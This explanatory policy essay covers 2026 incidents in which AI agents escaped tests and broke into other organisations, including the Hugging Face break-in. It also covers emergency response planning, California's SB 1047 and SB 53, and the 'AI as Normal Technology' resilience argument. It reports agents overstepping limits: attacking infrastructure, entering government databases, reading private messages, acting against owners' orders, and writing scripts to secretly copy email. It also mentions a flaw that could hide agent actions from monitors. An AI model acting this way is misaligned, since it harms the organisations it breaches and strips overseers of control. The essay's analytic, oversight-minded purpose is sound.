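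An article in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents had any will of their own. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, vast amounts of computing power and a badly secured place to work. The article compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. It criticizes people for drawing conclusions about ordinary AI products from how models behave in extreme conditions.

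OpenAI's findings support much of this account. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce how often it attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The company also had a monitoring system that would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests.

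None of this refutes Russell, because loss of control does not require a machine with a will. In September a United Nations scientific panel defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July incident meets part of that definition. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but it could still stop them, and it began to do so on the day it noticed what they were doing. The main failure was not watching its agents closely enough.

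Most preparations are the same whether or not the agents have intentions. Either way, a company whose servers are under attack by hundreds of agents has to shut them out, and developers need secure test environments. Sceptics can also support a forceful response. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, dismisses talk of science fiction, but he is suing OpenAI and blames a culture there that puts growth ahead of safety, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*.

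The disagreement matters more for how long those preparations will work. If careless security was the main cause, a developer that fixes its security can keep building more capable models. If the cause lies in how developers train models, each new model may be better at finding the remaining gaps. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI has acted on both explanations by tightening security and starting to reward models in training for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible.

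### Other incidents in 2026

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still considers the July break-in the most severe incident of its kind involving its models, but there have been several others. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped tests and entered other organisations' systems. Cross also cites an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

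The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, may have the most sensitive data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Entering such a database is serious, but it does not establish that the agents read or copied anyone's medical records.

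Incidents involving American government websites were milder. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

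By November, people were reporting unwanted behaviour by assistants in everyday use. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and reminded the employee to answer one. Meta called such cases isolated. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's assistants had made 31 failed attempts in five days to get into its employees' accounts, although one assistant's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. Agents running on Google's Gemini took part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit organisation. The cases at Meta and NewCore are trivial compared with the July break-in, but they make it harder to believe that agents disobey only in extreme tests.

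On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour was an unintended effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

Counts of incidents vary widely because people count different things. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Even those 80 are self-reported, and many may have harmed no one. The larger numbers are poor evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

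### Pauses and inquiries

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. After the July break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on new models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also moved staff to security and safety work and acknowledged significant expense and delay.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The exercise also uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool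 that many websites use. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

OpenAI used the 11-day delay well by the standard applied to GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, because it made repairs that will last. But OpenAI is the main source for how complete those repairs are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

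OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this was because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were by then calling for the industry to slow down. Giving up a release is better evidence of real concern than a public statement, because it costs the company sales.

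Officials responded more slowly. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Türkiye Gazetesi (*OpenAI ve Anthropic'e soruşturma! 700'den fazla ajan kontrolden çıktı*). The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, though there are some exemptions for research.

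California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair business practices. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is negligible for OpenAI, though the court might count differently. The state's more important demand is for an order that would change how the company tests its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, informed the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

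### What an emergency plan contains

Prevention failed in July, and it will presumably fail again. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), had already recommended that governments and developers prepare for such failures. Its advice includes protecting model weights from theft and building a culture in which staff take safety seriously. A plan has to settle several practical matters in advance, and some of its parts already exist.

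| Part of the plan | What people must settle beforehand | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Which behaviour counts as a warning, and who watches for it | Monitoring of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests |
| Reporting | Whom staff must tell, inside and outside the company | Stricter internal rules at OpenAI, notices to affected organisations, and some legal duties |
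| Shutdown | Who can stop a system, and how quickly | A 30-minute rule at OpenAI for the most severe alerts, with automatic shutdown still in development |
| Recovery | How to repair systems and replace stolen credentials | Ordinary computer security practice, which Hugging Face followed |
| Rehearsal | Whether the plan works under pressure | Simulated crisis meetings |

Detection has attracted the most work. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats it as "indications and warning", intelligence agencies' term for signs of a coming attack. But signs are useless if they don't reach someone who can act. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs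 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed warnings. A rule about whom to tell might have helped more in this case than a better detector.

OpenAI has since written stricter rules. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may not have worked the first time it was needed. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI's systems detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

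A developer can tolerate many false alarms of this kind, because stopping a test wastes only some computing time. But stopping an agent that schedules surgeries at a hospital could itself hurt people. Anyone who depends on agents for essential work therefore needs a way to do that work without them, or nobody will dare to stop them.

Governments have less practice at shutting systems down. The American order that suspended access to Anthropic's models in June relied on export controls, which were written for other purposes. An order wouldn't help much if somebody had stolen a model's weights, because the thief could run copies anywhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Since nobody can respond to the second kind after it starts, Gruetzemacher wants investment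 beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack. The July break-in was far milder than either kind.

Hugging Face recovered well but had trouble analysing the attack. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the damaged servers and replaced the credentials. It then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. Virus researchers had run into the same problem with biological questions. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. This is sensible advice, although attackers can use open models too.

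Some governments and researchers have begun to plan for larger emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China published guidance in September 2025 on responding to security emergencies at generative AI services, and classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In the United States, RAND runs exercises that simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members during an AI crisis. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life. In that case a country would need to rehearse its response regularly, as it does for floods, and keep enough trained people to handle several incidents at once.

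## From California's vetoed safety bill to the laws of 2025 and 2026

The public learned about the July break-in largely because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish what they knew. Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to report serious incidents and keep dangerous models off the market, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose how they are addressing the danger. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

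### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. A supercomputer doing a billion billion calculations a second would take over three years to do that many. The bill also covered models made by spending more than $10 million to train a covered model further.

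State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision, by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which served as a rough test of uplift.

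Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to those other people had downloaded. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

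The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. The bill required developers to take reasonable care but did not make them pay for every harm done with their models. A court could have compared a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

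### The arguments and the veto

Wiener argued that the bill merely put into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Putting those promises into law matters because a company under pressure from competitors can drop a voluntary one. In a California State Senate press release after the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the decision a gamble because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

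That description omits the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the hardest part to defend. Nobody can measure such risks well. Even Active Site's laboratory trial could not establish whether AI helped novices, yet a developer would have had to judge the risk before release and defend that judgement in court afterwards. The duty of care also covered versions that other people modified, which would have worried anyone planning to publish an open model.

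Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that such laws come too early. As Paul Ohm explains in a review for the legal journal Jotwell, they think anything legislators do now about superintelligence will turn out to address the wrong problems, and they cite SB 1047 as an example. They may be right about superintelligence, but the bill also covered cyberattacks, and within two years Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

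In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for concern, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to even its most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

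The point about small models is sound, but it supports covering more models. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the same general-purpose model can answer customers' emails and questions about pathogens. Newsom does not seem to have considered the size threshold reason enough to reject a bill, since he later signed SB 53, which uses the same one.

### What changed in SB 53

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. In between, a group of experts he had appointed recommended that the state gather more evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions, making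 them disclose the evidence, and giving officials some means of checking it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must be published and followed, but the developer sets the standard |
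| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 per cent of training computing costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

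SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address such risks and how they protect model weights. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

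The law bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on how those concerns are being handled. But the new protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

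*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm.

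### Disclosure and a required level of safety

SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a developer's precautions were inadequate. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer for having no framework, breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it, but not for having a weak one. A company can therefore comply more easily by promising less.

A developer can also lower its standard, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic redefined its CB-2 threshold, outsiders could compare the old and new wording and criticise the change, but they could not make the company reverse it.

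Disclosure can still help us prepare. Investors, customers and journalists can press a company to improve a plan that is worse than its competitors', and legislators can learn which precautions are practical before requiring them. Requiring disclosure also does much less harm than a mistaken ban would. But disclosure alone does not make a dangerous model safe, and officials need enough expertise to understand what companies disclose.

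### The July break-in and the reporting rule

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first obvious test of SB 53's reporting rule. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state considered the incident below the threshold for reporting. Two of the law's four categories of incident require death or injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Investigators had found little evidence that OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive people.

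According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. No publicly known incident has triggered the duty to report. Developers may have reported others without the public knowing, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

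SB 1047 would probably have covered more. An incident could count if a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI admitted its part the day after tracing the attack. The deadline might have mattered for the early warning signs in late May, though the company could have argued that they did not raise the risk of critical harm. The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable testing.

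Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated. But the law's required annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. If Californians want companies to report break-ins that injure nobody, legislators will have to change the definition of an incident.

### Other states, auditors and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. In October 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) pointed out that she could ask for amendments to align the two laws more closely, which would weaken the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of laws. Hochul signed the bill that December. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

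The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 tried to deal with this problem. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and in its original form offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

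The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, tries to avoid this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence. It also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a level of safety. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, explains that the bill holds developers and verifiers to the same standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, but someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate mitigation.

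On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it was an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, developers also voluntarily let American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Companies could begin both measures without waiting for Congress, but could also abandon them when competition made them inconvenient.

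### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the White House's view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

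An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure from the White House can affect what states pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with added protections for children. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how the bill cleared a committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader. The letter may not have been the only reason the bill died.

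In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which would make the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois federal law.

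In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the beginning of December, Congress had passed no law overriding state frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's main attempts to override them as an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement.

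### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Critics repeated the charge in 2026 as large developers supported further legislation. TVW describes sceptics who think talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour the largest companies.

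Anthropic supported SB 53, but that proves little, since a company might back a law because it is good, bad for rivals, or both. Better evidence would be rules that cost small competitors more than they cost the companies backing them, start-ups that gave up training large models because of those rules, or documents showing that a company had asked for provisions to exclude rivals.

The first part of the charge fits SB 53 badly. The law's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes most start-ups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, when the law was new, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded its computing threshold. Amodei made a similar point in reply to Sacks. But a law that requires what the leading companies already do costs them little, and it costs more for a large competitor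 starting from nothing. Supporters would answer that the law most needs to reach that competitor.

The technology industry's cost estimates cover a much wider range of laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association expects overriding state AI laws with federal rules to improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Matt Schruers, its president, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for laws on age checks or chatbot use, which apply to many more companies than SB 53 does.

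In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* considered it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had criticised fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. The proposal would close a gap in the law, and it would also require competitors to pay for monitoring that OpenAI was already expanding.

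The evidence that the industry weakened the rules is stronger than the evidence that it used them to exclude rivals. After lobbying, the maximum penalty fell by nine-tenths to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. People also move between the companies and the institutions that advise on regulating them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others discloses this, along with an adviser's move to OpenAI. Such moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they are a good reason to want auditors and officials who don't expect to work for the companies they check.

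### What each side should want from the law

Sceptics have good reasons to accept disclosure, because it costs little and, if the danger is exaggerated, several years of honest reports should help to show it. They can reasonably resist penalties for risks that nobody can measure, and ask for rules that expire unless legislators renew them. The June draft would have ended its audits and its override of state laws after three years. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected to stopping states from responding for that long.

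People who fear catastrophe should want more than disclosure, since a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. They could ask legislators to decide in advance what evidence would trigger stricter duties. The trigger could be a crux from the forecasting collaboration, a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A law could require the developer of any such system to satisfy an independent auditor before using it further. Sceptics could accept this rule because they think such a finding very unlikely and so expect the rule never to apply.

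Both sides should also want companies to report incidents that hurt nobody. Airlines and regulators learn from near misses rather than waiting for crashes. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, California's first annual summary could leave out every break-in by AI agents in 2026.

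## The resilience programme of "AI as Normal Technology"

SB 53 and similar laws regulate the companies that build frontier models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put more effort into protecting the hospitals, power grids and software that attackers might target with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society as deeply, but over decades. They also think people can keep control of it mostly with methods that engineers and regulators already know.

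### Why they expect change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people tend to call AI progress into several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to rearrange their work before they gain much from them. Rapid invention does little to speed up the later stages.

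"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else gained little. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits hardly showed in the productivity figures. The benefits came once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used it but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

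Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help to a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that caution and regulation will keep adoption slow in this kind of work.

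This is a good argument about jobs and productivity, but criminals don't have to satisfy regulators or retrain a workforce. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

### Power and control

People who expect superintelligence often picture a scale of intelligence with animals near the bottom, humans above them and a future AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale is meaningless and that people should worry about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think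 the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. For people to lose control, a capable system would have to gain power and then use it against them. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, hoping it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing it from gaining power.

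Engineers already have many ways to do this. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its job requires, so an assistant that prepares a company's payments does not need authority to send them. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, monitoring can alert staff to strange behaviour, and designers can make important actions reversible. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new circuit breakers halted trading when something went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve them without thinking.

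### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent most accidents because unreliable products sell badly, with regulation to fill the gaps. In an arms race, however, companies could cut corners on safety to beat their rivals. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies did this when they could leave others to bear the consequences. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear the consequences themselves.

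"AI as Normal Technology" presents self-driving cars as an encouraging modern case. Waymo, which the paper describes as the most careful developer, became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Social media went worse, because tracing a social harm to a feed is much harder than tracing an injury to a car. The paper leaves out military AI altogether, a large omission in a discussion of arms races.

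Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. An attacker can break a crime into innocent-looking tasks, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. Refusing every suspicious request will obstruct honest users, as virus researchers have found, but refusing fewer will help some criminals. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be "downstream", where an attack would do its damage.

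"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend, as the most speculative danger. "Speculative" here means that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares this danger to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

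In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, much as Pinker did, that nobody would give such a system that much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly were to steal them or ignore traffic laws, its owners would switch it off long before it ran anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they consider deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. If they are right, inequality, lost jobs and mass surveillance deserve more attention than takeover.

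### Defending a hospital against phishing

"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing as an example of downstream defence. Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. It uses AI to search the staff's public profiles and write each employee a plausible email that appears to come from a colleague and links to a fake login page. A model writing one of these emails can't distinguish it from ordinary office correspondence.

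In this example, which uses invented figures, the group sends 1,000 emails. If it doesn't use AI, the hospital's filter stops 90 per cent of them, and one in twenty of the people who receive the rest type in their passwords, so the group gets five passwords. By improving the emails, AI doubles both the number that get past the filter and the share of recipients who type in their passwords, so the group gets 20 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1).

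The hospital responds by requiring staff to log in with a physical security key as well as a password. If this makes 95 per cent of stolen passwords useless, the group can use only one of its 20, compared with five before it had AI. This defence does not require restricting any AI model.

One password may still be enough to start an attack, so the hospital also has to limit the damage. If a receptionist's account can't open the pharmacy's records, a thief who steals the receptionist's password can't open them either. Technicians can restore locked files from backups that the attackers can't reach. Nurses who have practised with paper charts can look after patients in the meantime. These measures would help equally whether the email came from a person, a chatbot or an agent acting on its own initiative, and none depends on a forecast of superintelligence.

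But thousands of hospitals would each have to do this, and many have little money or expertise to spare. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk. Project Glasswing's search for software flaws would help with only part of their problem. As one specialist told Fortune (2026), Mythos does little about social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person instead of a machine.

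### What they want governments to do

Because Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts of catastrophe and expect experts to keep disagreeing, they prefer measures that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions proved wrong. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They want governments to fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and tell scientists what kinds of evidence would help officials make decisions.

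The larger aim of "AI as Normal Technology" is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. The paper sorts resilience measures into four groups and concedes that the last group could backfire.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If AI became hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical expertise in government, research on risks, openness from developers, international cooperation | Would still help |
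| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Would still help |
| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Open models, broad access for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

Much of this is unexciting, which may be why governments have done so little of it. Resilience requires passing laws, providing money and getting many agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the American government has become bad at all three. A president can instead restrict a few companies by order, and voters may enjoy seeing the burden fall on the companies that created the danger.

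### The case against restricting AI to a few holders

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it, bans on open models, and export controls. They think these policies would do little good for long. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which few people can make. AI has no equivalent material, the main techniques are public, and training gets cheaper. They estimated in May 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best. Governments would need ever stricter controls to maintain that gap.

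"AI as Normal Technology" warns above all that drastic intervention would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. If only a few suppliers were permitted, thousands of businesses would depend on the same models and share the same weaknesses, like the many Microsoft Windows machines that computer worms spread through in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and the companies that held the licences would gain wealth and political power. Governments that trusted the restriction might also neglect other defences, and a leak or a cheaper training method could then suddenly defeat it.

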